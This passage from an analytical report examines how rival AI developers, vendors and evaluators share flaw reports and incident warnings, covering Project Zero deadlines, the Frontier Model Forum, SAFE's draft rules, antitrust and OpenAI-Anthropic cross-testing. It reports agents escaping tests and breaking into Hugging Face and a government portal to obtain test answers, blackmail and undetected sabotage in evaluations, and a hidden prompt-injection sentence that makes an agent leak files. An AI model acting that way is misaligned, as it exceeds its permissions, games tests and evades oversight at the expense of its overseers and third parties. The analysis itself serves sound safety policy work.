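| Linux | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| All vendors | 346 | 294 | 61 |

Google fixed flaws faster than Apple and Microsoft, so a suspicious rival might wonder whether it got advance notice. Schoen says the team treats Google's Chrome browser as an outside researcher would, and credits Chrome's frequent releases for the faster fixes. The phone figures partly support him. Fixes took an average of 72 days for Google's Pixel, 72 for Samsung and 70 for Apple's iOS, though the Pixel average comes from only six flaws.

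Inside Google, typically only the team and a few engineers who work with it part-time can read a report about another company's product before publication. The rest of Google has to wait, even if it uses the flawed software, which the team admits can be awkward.

Since July 2025 the team has also announced the existence of each flaw within about a week of reporting it. The team names the vendor, the product and the deadline but withholds the technical details. Willis (2025), who announced this trial for Project Zero, said it was mainly meant to alert companies that build products on the flawed software, because fixes often take a long time to reach them. In the running example, C would learn from such a notice that B's model had a problem, but attackers would not learn how to exploit it.

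The public list also lets outsiders check whether Google treats its own products more leniently than other companies' products. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws past their deadline on 3 November 2026. Five were in Google's own Pixel phones or Android, and the sixth was in a Samsung product. A team trying to make its employer look good could have left those five out.

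### Complaints about the deadline

Microsoft made the best-known complaint in January 2015, after Google published a Windows flaw two days before the planned fix, even though Microsoft had asked it to wait. In Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Chris Betz wrote that Google's decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". He added that Microsoft did not think it would be right to look for flaws in competitors' products, press for a fix by a certain date, and then publish details that criminals could use.

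The complaint has some force, because waiting two more days would probably not have harmed Google. But Google would then have had to decide which requests deserved an exception. It refused Apple an extra week at around the same time, according to Silicon UK's *Google Project Zero Changes Disclosure Policy*, and either company would have had good reason to object if Google had given more time only to the other. The 14-day extension that Google introduced the next month was a sensible compromise because any vendor with a fix on the way could ask for it.

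The two companies also disagree about how dangerous early publication is. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference, because turning one into a working attack takes skills that would let the attacker find other flaws anyway. Microsoft said that criminals attack far more often when details come out before a fix. Neither company is neutral, and Project Zero's argument is weaker for the hidden sentence in B's office agent, because anyone could copy and paste it.

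Schneier (2017), a security expert who supports publishing flaws to put pressure on vendors, wondered in *Google Discloses Details of an Unpatched Microsoft Vulnerability* what competitive pressure Google's team was under to find embarrassing flaws in rivals' products. A deadline can't fix this problem, because the team chooses where to look and the deadline starts running only when it files a report. In the November 2026 list, 33 of the 44 flaws still within their deadline were Apple's and three were in Google's own software. That doesn't prove bias, since most of the Apple flaws are in code that handles images and may come from one productive project, and Apple's rivals also benefit when researchers study such code. But outsiders can't tell from the list what the team decided not to examine.

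Project Zero tightened its disclosure policy on 13 November 2026. It now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it, and has dropped the 14-day extension and the extra 30 days users had to install a fix. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The main reason is that AI helps attackers find the same flaws sooner and turn fixes into attacks almost at once. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and says negotiating with vendors over each one is becoming unmanageable.

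Three exceptions remain: flaws that attackers are already using fall under a separate Google policy, the team may publish early if someone else has made the details public, and a vendor may ask for publication of its own flaw. Hardware flaws may also get more time in rare cases, as with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that Google kept quiet about for 216 days. That delay was reasonable because processors are hard to repair, but it also suited Google, whose own computers depended on such processors.

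Vendors that Google consulted feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also warned that a harsh deadline could push them to fix Project Zero's findings before more serious flaws, or lead some vendors to stop trying. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* that software maintainers would "burn out and give up". The gradual schedule addresses only the first worry. The same 30-day deadline applies to a company with thousands of engineers, which can probably meet it, and to a volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings, who may not.

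Anthropic is also shortening its limit, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Nobody yet knows how Google's or Anthropic's policy will affect fix times, so the 95.5% figure may not hold under the new rules.

### Visibility, exit and the kind of information

| Case | Could outsiders see favouritism? | Could members leave? | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabre and Apollo | Yes for the order of flights, much less for ease of booking | Not without losing many travel agents | Rivals' flights and fares |
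| TradeLens | Probably not, had there been any | Yes | Cargo data from rivals and their customers |
| Exchanges' price feed | Yes, because the better feeds were openly for sale | No, except by paying the same exchanges for private data | Prices that all traders need |
| Project Zero | Yes after a report, but not in the choice of targets | There was no membership to give up | Mostly flaws in one company's products |

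Visibility helped, but it wasn't enough to end a conflict of interest. Anyone with a Sabre terminal could compare the order of the flights with the timetable, so regulators could write a rule against bias and check it. Everyone could also see that the exchanges sold better data than they gave the public, yet that conflict outlasted a federal order. The difference may be that display bias set most airlines against two of their competitors, whereas the exchanges all shared the same interest. In an AI hub, most developers would want to stop A from delaying reports about their flaws, but they might all be content with a hub that told the public little.

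TradeLens's participants were free to leave, which protected them from an operator they didn't fully trust. That freedom may also have hurt the platform, whether or not Maersk ever did anything wrong. The airlines, by contrast, stayed with systems whose operators treated them badly, and the systems flourished. A growing membership is therefore weak evidence that an operator is fair, especially if the members can't realistically leave.

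None of the cases is a good test of how a competitor handles shared threats. Spectre and Meltdown come closest because they affected much of the industry, but Google's interests there were similar to everyone else's. The airline and shipping cases concern commercial data that the owner already knows, such as United's timetable in American's system, so the operator couldn't keep it secret from the owner. Of the four operators, only Project Zero regularly knew something about a rival's product that the rival didn't, and it committed itself to a public disclosure deadline.

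## Sharing AI incidents and threats through bodies run by developers and vendors

Google's Project Zero publishes its deadlines and lists the flaws it has reported, so Apple or Microsoft can check how Google treats them. AI developers have been exchanging warnings through the Frontier Model Forum since 2025, but outsiders can check very little of what they share. SAFE, an exchange drafted by contributors from Nvidia, Cisco and other suppliers, has published its proposed rules, but the developers whose models caused the best-known incidents haven't joined.

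### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a non-profit association supported by its member firms, with its own executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum sells no models, so it isn't a competing operator. But the firms it depends on are all developers, so it resembles the fee-funded non-profit described at the start and may be tempted to treat its members leniently and neglect other firms.

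According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum's staff first tried sharing information through briefings on material that members were publishing anyway. Anthropic had described several jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and OpenAI had written reports about attackers. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms. Meanwhile, the members' lawyers and technical experts spent about a year working out what else the firms could tell one another.

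All the members signed the resulting agreement in March 2025. It is voluntary and covers three categories.

| Category in the agreement | Examples the Forum gives | Type of information in the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, corrupted training data | A rival-specific flaw, or a common threat if it works on several models |
| Threats | Possible attackers, routes of attack, technical signs of an attack | Common threat |
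| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, model autonomy | Information about capabilities |

The exchange has a narrower scope than the table suggests, because the Forum says it is meant for major risks to national security and public safety. The hidden sentence that makes B's office agent leak files is an adversarial input, so it seems to belong in the first category. It is less clear whether stolen office files are a serious enough risk, and a member that preferred to say nothing could argue that they aren't.

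It wouldn't need the argument, though, because the agreement is voluntary. If A's own engineers find the flaw in B's agent, A can keep it to itself. The Forum's staff have no product to protect and might forward every report the same day, but they can't forward one that A never sent. Having someone other than a competitor run the hub therefore deals with the operator's conflict of interest, but each member still faces a very similar choice when deciding whether to send a report.

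### What the Forum reports about its own work

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, was encouraging but limited. It reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols, and that this had helped them improve their models' security. The Forum had also used the shared information to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions about biology or computer security that could come from either a defender or an attacker.

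There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the update contains no counts, dates or cases, and the agreement isn't public. The Forum has described some of the agreement's terms, such as the limits on how members may use what they receive, but outsiders can't check its description against the text.

Even a total would omit the most important information, which is whether members tell rivals about weaknesses that only the rivals' models have. Suppose A's staff find 40 jailbreaks in a year, of which 25 work on A's model as well as on others, and 15 work only on B's. A shares the 25 and keeps the 15. The Forum could then truthfully announce that A had shared 25 jailbreaks, even though A had told B nothing about the other 15. To judge whether rivals are helping one another, an outsider would need to know how many reports concerned another member's product and how many days passed between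 finding each flaw and sharing it.

Some of the secrecy is sensible, since a public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to a yearly count or a median delay. Attackers also seem unlikely to benefit from reading the confidentiality rules, although the firms may have legal or commercial reasons for not publishing them.

The exchange began as members-only. The Forum plans to pilot voluntary sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier developers, and to build separate channels to governments where needed. Until then, a smaller developer such as Cohere cannot take part, even if a jailbreak that the six are discussing also works on its model. The Forum also wants to share tools that are too sensitive to publish, which would make admission more valuable and give existing members more power over those not yet admitted.

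### Cooperation against copying

In April 2026, leading American developers reportedly shared information about adversarial distillation, in which a company asks another developer's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This seems encouraging because the firms compete hard with one another.

Pooling information is useful here. Suppose a copier needs 50,000 answers and spreads its questions evenly over five developers. Each developer sees 10,000 questions, which might look like ordinary business use. If the five compare accounts, payment details and wording, they are much more likely to notice that they share a customer.

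But a developer that cared only about money would cooperate too. If someone copies B's model and sells the copy cheaply, the copy also competes with A, so A has little to gain from B's misfortune. In the forwarding model from earlier, suppose A's gain g is zero, its own loss s is $10 million, and the chance of harm is 20%. Staying silent then costs A $2 million on average, even if nobody can ever discover that it did so, while passing the warning on costs $0.5 million.

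The distillation case is evidence that rivals can cooperate against a common threat, but it is only weak evidence about anything else, because an honest operator and a selfish one would have done the same thing. Stopping distillation may improve safety, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but the developers would want to protect their products even without that reason.

The experience may still make later cooperation easier, because engineers at rival firms now know whom to call and the lawyers have seen an exchange take place. Forwarding a warning is now simpler, which helps when the obstacle is practical difficulty. A better test of cooperation would be a developer privately telling a competitor about a flaw that only the competitor's product has. The Forum's update doesn't describe such a case, though its members may well have had one.

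### What happens to reports from outside researchers

Longpre and colleagues found that developers seldom seem to share flaw reports with competitors, which appears to conflict with the Forum's account. Both could be right, because they looked at different things.

Longpre and colleagues compared the 12 reporting channels by their general rules, such as what they accept and whom they inform, and by the individual questions on their forms. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted people at 32 organisations, including nine from AI developers and one from the Forum. Security researchers tried early versions of a new reporting system by entering real flaws they had found before.

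Four of the 12 channels belong to developers. OpenAI has two, and Anthropic and Google have one each. Three of the four have some arrangement for sharing or coordination, but that doesn't prove warnings reach competitors, with whom these developers seldom seem to share.

This method could easily miss confidential exchanges. If OpenAI sent Anthropic a jailbreak through the Forum, a comparison of public forms and policies wouldn't reveal it, and people at either company might not have been free to mention it. The consultations also ended only five months after the members signed their agreement. The finding suggests that a researcher who reports a flaw to one developer has no good reason to assume the others will hear of it.

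The researchers have interests in this comparison. One of the four lead authors works at Hugging Face, and another contributor works at Google. They and their colleagues also built a reporting system, FLARE-AI, which looks more necessary if the existing channels are poor. These interests don't make the comparison wrong, and readers can check much of it against the forms.

FLARE-AI removes most of the operator's discretion. In the running example, the researcher first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the system doesn't accept because even possessing it can be a crime. The system then asks only the questions relevant to her case. She must give six answers and can give up to 30. The system turns her answers into a report that other organisations'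 software can read and suggests where to send it.

She can download the report and handle everything herself, or send it simultaneously to any she chooses from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. By default, the system stores nothing. If she picks B and CERT/CC, both receive the hidden sentence, and A cannot withhold it for two weeks.

The drawback is that nobody checks the report or manages its release. B may receive many confused submissions along with the urgent one. If the researcher also sends the report to A and C, both learn about B's weakness before B has repaired it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the distribution system and that large organisations may find it easier to connect to than small ones. They haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs, and most of the organisations they consulted are in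 North America and Europe.

FLARE-AI also does nothing about flaws that A's own staff discover, which are the easiest for A to hide.

### SAFE's draft rules

SAFE, by contrast, obliges its members to report. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which launched on 27 July 2026 with roughly two dozen founding members and had more than 120 by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The alliance formed shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to get the test's answers.

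According to Axios, the draft would require members to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's computer system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator begins to suspect that this is unauthorised. Members would also have to report certain near misses and keep detailed evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions and the credentials it used.

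Good intentions wouldn't exempt a developer from reporting. If a model attacked a real company because it mistook the company for part of a simulation, the developer would still have to report the attack. The rule fits the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents so closely that the drafters very probably had them in mind.

The main deadlines, from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive, are these:

| Time limit | What the member would do |
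|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary account, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

Suppose B is a member and its agent sends a customer's files to an attacker on a Monday. If B notices the same day, it tells the customer by Thursday and SAFE by Friday. This improves on a hub where every warning passes through the operator, because the customer hears directly from B and nobody at SAFE can delay the message.

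The scheme's weak point is how it warns C, which built its own product on B's model and may have the same flaw. If B doesn't count C as an affected organisation, C has to wait for SAFE to analyse the report and work out who else is in danger. The deadlines in the table all apply to members, and neither Axios nor Cybersecurity Dive mentions one for SAFE itself. C might learn of the problem only from B's public account 30 days later, and B could postpone that for security, legal or investigative reasons.

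SAFE would also look for failures that recur across many reports and recommend controls against them. The Linux Foundation envisages published tests, detection rules and model configurations that any organisation could use. These would help firms that never joined and pose less risk to the member that reported the incident, because they can leave out whose agent failed.

The emphasis on near misses has support outside the alliance. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine, in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that he expects them to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. He also said that existing systems for software flaws fit agents badly. When an agent finds and uses access it shouldn't have had, there may be no faulty code to fix, so other firms need a description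 of how the agent behaved.

Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE is modelled on NASA's aviation reporting scheme. He compared an agent's harness, the software through which it uses tools and acts, to a flight recorder. But flight recorders are separate from NASA's scheme, which mainly collects written accounts from pilots and other staff. They go to accident investigators, who have legal powers to demand evidence. SAFE would have no such powers, so it would have to persuade developers to hand over records that might embarrass them or help someone suing them.

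Another Nvidia executive, Julien Soriano, reported "very little pushback" and said that people want to share. He is in a position to know what other firms told Nvidia, but he was also promoting the proposal, and agreeing with a draft doesn't oblige a company to share anything. Members' willingness won't be clear until one of them has to describe a break-in by its own agent within four business days.

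### Who would run SAFE

The Linux Foundation proposes that SAFE operate neutrally, under independent governance that represents the whole industry. No single vendor or part of the industry would control its findings, and government agencies could take part only as observers. If SAFE worked as described, it would be close to what Provan and Kenis call a separate administrator.

These are good principles, but the Linux Foundation's announcement doesn't explain how to carry them out. It omits the number of seats and votes, how the seats would be filled, and any rule for when a board member's employer is the subject of a report. It also doesn't specify who would read the confidential reports. That could matter to a member whose records went to experts employed by Cisco or CrowdStrike, because both companies sell security products and could improve them using early knowledge of how agents fail.

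The Open Secure AI Alliance also takes a side in the commercial argument over open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On its website, under the heading *AI security has to be built in the open*, it calls them "foundational to secure AI" and argues that they spread competition to chips, applications and services. Many of its members would benefit if more customers chose open models, and Nvidia sells chips to run them on. The alliance may be right about security, but a developer of closed models has reason to wonder whether SAFE would describe its models' failures more harshly than those of open models, even if the draft promises to apply the same process to both.

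Fernandez and Gould's study of American health policy found that some government bodies that acted as go-betweens were influential only if they took no public position. The alliance took one before SAFE had received any reports. Infosecurity Magazine calls the alliance "NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance". That may be unfair to the other members, but firms will consider such impressions when deciding whether to hand over their secrets.

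OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined when the draft came out. That was only eight days after the alliance's launch, so their absence is weak evidence of their motives. It is still serious in practice, because the two developers whose agents had just broken into other companies would have had no obligation to report under SAFE's rules. Hugging Face could have reported the attack as a victim, but it could see only what the agents did on its own servers. OpenAI has the records of what the agents were trying to do and what else they attempted.

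Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the alliance and the Forum, so they could recognise when a jailbreak discussed by developers explains an incident that a bank reported to SAFE. In Burt's terms, they span a structural hole, a gap between two groups with few other connections. They could also profit from information that only they can see, but confidentiality rules that prevent this might also stop them from connecting the two groups' warnings.

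### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open models. Both companies had helped draft SAFE, and Hugging Face was the best-known victim of the incidents that led to it.

The purchase makes the promise about vendor control harder to keep, but how much harder depends on whether power stays with the five named drafters (Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat) or moves to the wider membership. If each drafter had one vote, Nvidia's share would rise from 20% to 40%, and it would need only one ally for a majority. Two votes would hardly matter if all 120 or so members had one each. SAFE could adopt the rule that the SEC wanted for American stock exchanges, which would have made companies with the same owner vote as a group.

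Besides votes, business ties and access to information can also give a company influence. Nvidia competes with some developers by releasing its own models, but it also sells chips to many of them. A report that embarrassed a very large customer might be as awkward for Nvidia as one about its own software. Hugging Face can see attacks on the models and data it hosts, including those of Nvidia's competitors. Before the purchase, a developer whose model had been tampered with there could discuss it with a company independent of the big chip makers, but afterwards it would be giving the information to a subsidiary of one.

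Nothing suggests that Nvidia has misused its position in SAFE, and it would have had little opportunity to do so thus far. In early September, the alliance's website still presented SAFE as a current request for comments. Rules on ownership, voting and access would be much easier to settle at that stage than after members had submitted their first reports.

### Antitrust as a reason and as an excuse

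The Forum and SAFE both bring competitors together to exchange information, which competition lawyers usually warn against. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If A learns that B will need three months to repair its agent, A may put off its next release or keep its prices high. Customers then get a worse deal even if the two firms never discussed prices. An injured customer or competitor can sue for three times its losses, so even a small risk may worry a company's lawyers.

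The antitrust risk depends heavily on what kind of information is shared. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a joint statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, they considered properly designed exchanges of technical information, such as the signs of an attack and the defences against it, unlikely to cause antitrust problems. They distinguished this from information about prices, output, customers, costs and business plans.

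By that standard, an attacker's method is about the safest thing for rivals to discuss. The hidden sentence that defeats B's agent is also technical, and B's engineers can fix the flaw without knowing anything about A's business. Sharing information about capabilities is much riskier, because it can show A how far B has progressed and perhaps when B plans to launch. Agreements to delay or slow releases are riskier still, because they restrict what the firms produce.

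A careful operator therefore has good reason to delay forwarding some reports. It may need to remove a launch date or have a lawyer read a capability finding first. The Forum took about a year to define what its members could share and to set up legal protections, which suggests the concern was real.

The same concern can also serve as an excuse. If A lets B's agent go on leaking files because it wants B's customers, and someone later finds out, A can say that its lawyers advised against contacting a competitor. In the forwarding model, with a 30% chance of discovery, silence would cost A 12 million dollars on average and bring in 10.5 million, so A forwards the warning. If the excuse reduces the damage from being caught from 100 million to 60 million, the expected cost of silence falls to 9.6 million, and A withholds the warning.

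Members can often tell whether antitrust law is the real reason for withholding a report or an excuse by asking exactly what the law prevents A from sending. If a report contains both the hidden sentence and B's launch date, A can remove the date and forward the rest to whoever needs it. An operator that cites antitrust for withholding the whole report should explain why it can't send part of it, particularly since the Forum's members have been exchanging jailbreaks without a special exemption.

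Clearer official guidance would lower the true cost of forwarding and make the excuse less believable. With a 30% chance of discovery, A forwards as long as forwarding costs less than 2 million dollars, so rules that saved A a long legal review could change its decision. According to Mondaq, the Justice Department also has a business review procedure, through which companies can describe a planned collaboration and ask how the department views it. Stanley Woodward, who leads its antitrust division, has said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. A hub operator that repeatedly cites legal doubts is less convincing if it has never asked for a meeting.

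Guidance shows companies how the agencies intend to use their discretion, and courts may find it persuasive. But only Congress can create an exemption, so a private plaintiff or a state can still sue.

### The dispute over an exemption

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver that would go beyond protecting warnings and let rival laboratories discuss slowing down together, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Within hours Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had each backed a version of the idea.

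Antitrust lawyers could understand why he thought a waiver was necessary. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out that a court might see a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. The existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such arrangements.

"Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told an audience in Washington, meaning that the leading firms would be protecting themselves from competition. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some lawmakers and smaller technology companies had similar worries. Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable when the firms asking for permission to slow down are already ahead, because a smaller developer that had to observe their limits might never catch up.

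Others argued that safety work didn't need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor and a sharp critic of large technology firms, said existing law was enough to deal with dangerous products. Woodward also thought the current framework could accommodate the companies' safety concerns.

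This disagreement is partly about two different proposals. Kanter's answer is convincing for a warning about the hidden sentence but much less so for an agreement to train models more slowly, which is the sort of coordination he and Ferguson distrust. A good argument against letting six companies set the pace of an industry doesn't justify stopping one of them from telling another that its agent leaks files. The two proposals have since become harder to separate, because AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig reported in October in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

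A narrower proposal, associated with Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, was already moving through Congress before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a limited antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Lawmakers often try to attach other measures to that bill because Congress treats it as one it must pass.

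It is still uncertain whether the exemption will become law. In November, lawmakers were still trying to add restrictions on chip exports to the same bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Because the Democrats won that month's elections, any proposal left over for the new Congress will face different committee leaders.

An exemption would probably help most with sharing information about capabilities. In the earlier example, A kept a full capability finding from C because forwarding it would have cost 5 million dollars, mostly because it contained commercial secrets. A would send the finding if the cost fell below 1.5 million dollars. Legal protection might help lower the cost, but A would still want to hide its progress from competitors before its launch.

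When the chance of discovery was only 10%, however, staying silent about the flaw in B's agent cost A 8 million dollars on average and won it 10 million in business from B's customers. A would therefore withhold that warning even if forwarding it were free. An exemption that permits A to speak to B would not change this, because A was not keeping quiet for lack of permission.

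## AI evaluation by rivals, shared contractors and evaluators that rivals own

When a researcher reports the hidden sentence that makes B's agent leak files, A can delay the report or remove detail from it, but A can't change whether the attack works. A has much more influence if it tests B's agent itself, because it can then shape the result as well as withhold it. It chooses which attacks to try, how often to retry them and what counts as a failure.

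A company that tests a rival's agent against its own can make its own look safer without publishing a false number. Suppose company A's agent fails on 2% of attacks hidden in emails and 12% of attacks hidden in spreadsheets, while company B's agent fails on 12% of the email attacks and 2% of the spreadsheet attacks. If A tries 900 email attacks and 100 spreadsheet attacks on each agent, its own fails 30 times and B's fails 110 times. With 100 email attacks and 900 spreadsheet attacks, the totals would be reversed. A could publish the first comparison and truthfully claim that it had tested both agents in the same way.

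### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reports its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's API, the paid connection that software developers use to access a model, and both relaxed some safeguards external to the models that would have interfered with the tests.

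Anthropic relied heavily on an auditing agent, a version of Claude that played the user in thousands of simulated conversations. Another copy of Claude scored the replies, usually without being told which model had written them. OpenAI tested whether Claude followed its instructions when users pushed against them, resisted jailbreaks, avoided making up answers and refrained from scheming (secretly working against the people in charge).

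| Test | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with harmful requests, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Excessive agreement with users | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had this problem to some degree |
| Blackmail in invented scenarios | Anthropic | o3 did it in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, in a modified version of the test |
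| Sabotage without a monitor noticing | Anthropic | Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's |
| Conflicting instructions | OpenAI | Claude did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Made-up answers | OpenAI | Claude refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made up more |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

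Each company published results that favoured its rival. Bowman and colleagues judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, although o4-mini did worse on some measures, including how readily it helped with misuse. OpenAI ranked Claude first at handling conflicting instructions. It had expected Claude to do well because its testers had developed the test prompts by attacking OpenAI's models.

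Some comparisons were unfair by accident. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software it had built for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of transcripts. In the sabotage test, the software discarded the models' hidden reasoning between steps, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini most. This probably made them look safer, since a model that does its tasks badly will also be bad at sabotage. Bowman and colleagues explain these problems, so readers can allow for them. A less candid evaluator could deliberately give a client's model poor tools and then report that it poses little danger.

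Both companies also had reasons to be polite. Each knew that the other would publish too, and they exchanged results beforehand to avoid misunderstandings. The models had been on the market for some time and both companies could point to newer, improved ones, so a bad result threatened few future sales. The exercise is good evidence that rivals can test each other fairly under these conditions, but much weaker evidence of what one company would write about a rival's new agent in the week before its launch.

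### Why a rival might test well or badly

A rival would be pleased to find faults in a competitor's agent, so it has a good reason to look hard for them, whereas a contractor that finds too many may lose a client. A rival may also think of tests that the developer hasn't. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests partly because they covered unusual situations outside its own priorities, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. However, most of the weaknesses the tests revealed matched problems OpenAI was already working on.

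The same motive may lead A to exaggerate. B can refute a false claim by running the attack itself, but that won't help if the attacks are real and A chose them to make B look bad. B would have to publish its own comparison with more spreadsheets, and customers would then have to choose between two rivals' tests.

A could also use its access to copy B's model. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, notes that anyone who can query a model can collect the outputs needed for distillation. In August 2025, the month the joint results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of Anthropic's terms of use in training GPT models, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. Mutual testing adds little to this risk when a model is already on sale, since a copier can buy access.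 Testing before release is riskier because it would also reveal B's progress to A.

Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. He argued that a developer would face enormous liability if it shipped a model after a rival had warned about it. That liability would make warnings hard to ignore, but it would also give the developer's lawyers a reason to refuse rivals access to the model. It would also let a rival delay the launch with a warning it didn't fully believe.

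### The proposed testing contract

A week after Musk's proposal, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had discussed a legally binding version of the 2025 exercise. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a South Korean account of that article, reports that the companies and their lawyers worked on the contract early in 2026. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data.

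No published account shows that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the cross-testing deal. A person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the deal before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint described the negotiations as still under way in September, as did Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) in late October. Ehsan reported that the companies had abandoned the deal, but relied on another outlet's summary, which gave no reason.

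The contract might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in even if it had been in force. The break-in involved an unreleased model, and according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese report *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the contract excluded unreleased models.

The ban on keeping data would make distillation harder, because a copier has to store the answers it trains on. It could also make the test results less convincing. Suppose Anthropic reported that a model had failed 40 of 1,000 tests and then deleted the conversations. If OpenAI disagreed about what counted as a failure, nobody could check. It is unclear from the public accounts whether a tester could keep evidence for its report. The ban also can't make one company's engineers forget how they beat another company's agent.

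### One contractor with several clients

Developers also hire outside evaluators, and rivals often hire the same ones. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, among the organisations that had tested its o3 model. Anthropic cited the same firm's work in its security evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had reached real organisations' systems, in some cases during tests. Fladgate lists containment failures at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Some took months to become public. For example, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, and Australia's prime minister disclosed it on 23 September. Neither Fladgate's list nor the survey shows whether Irregular took part in any test that went wrong, when it learned of a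 problem, or whether it told one client about another's, so they give no grounds for accusing the firm of withholding a warning or crediting it with giving one.

A shared contractor is in a good position to give such warnings. Suppose one runs a test for A and discovers that A's agent has reached a real company's network. If the contractor uses a similar set-up for B and C, it can check theirs the same afternoon. Its contract with A may forbid it to tell B and C why, but it could still fix their set-ups without mentioning A. If the contractor's own mistake caused the problem, it also has a conflict of interest, because B and C might stop hiring it if it told them.

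METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried a more open arrangement. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then published a joint report after the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose. Developers can learn from each other's experience through the joint report, but only from what each agrees to share.

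An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is also more attractive to attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Someone stole a key for using public models, and attackers later probed METR's public systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

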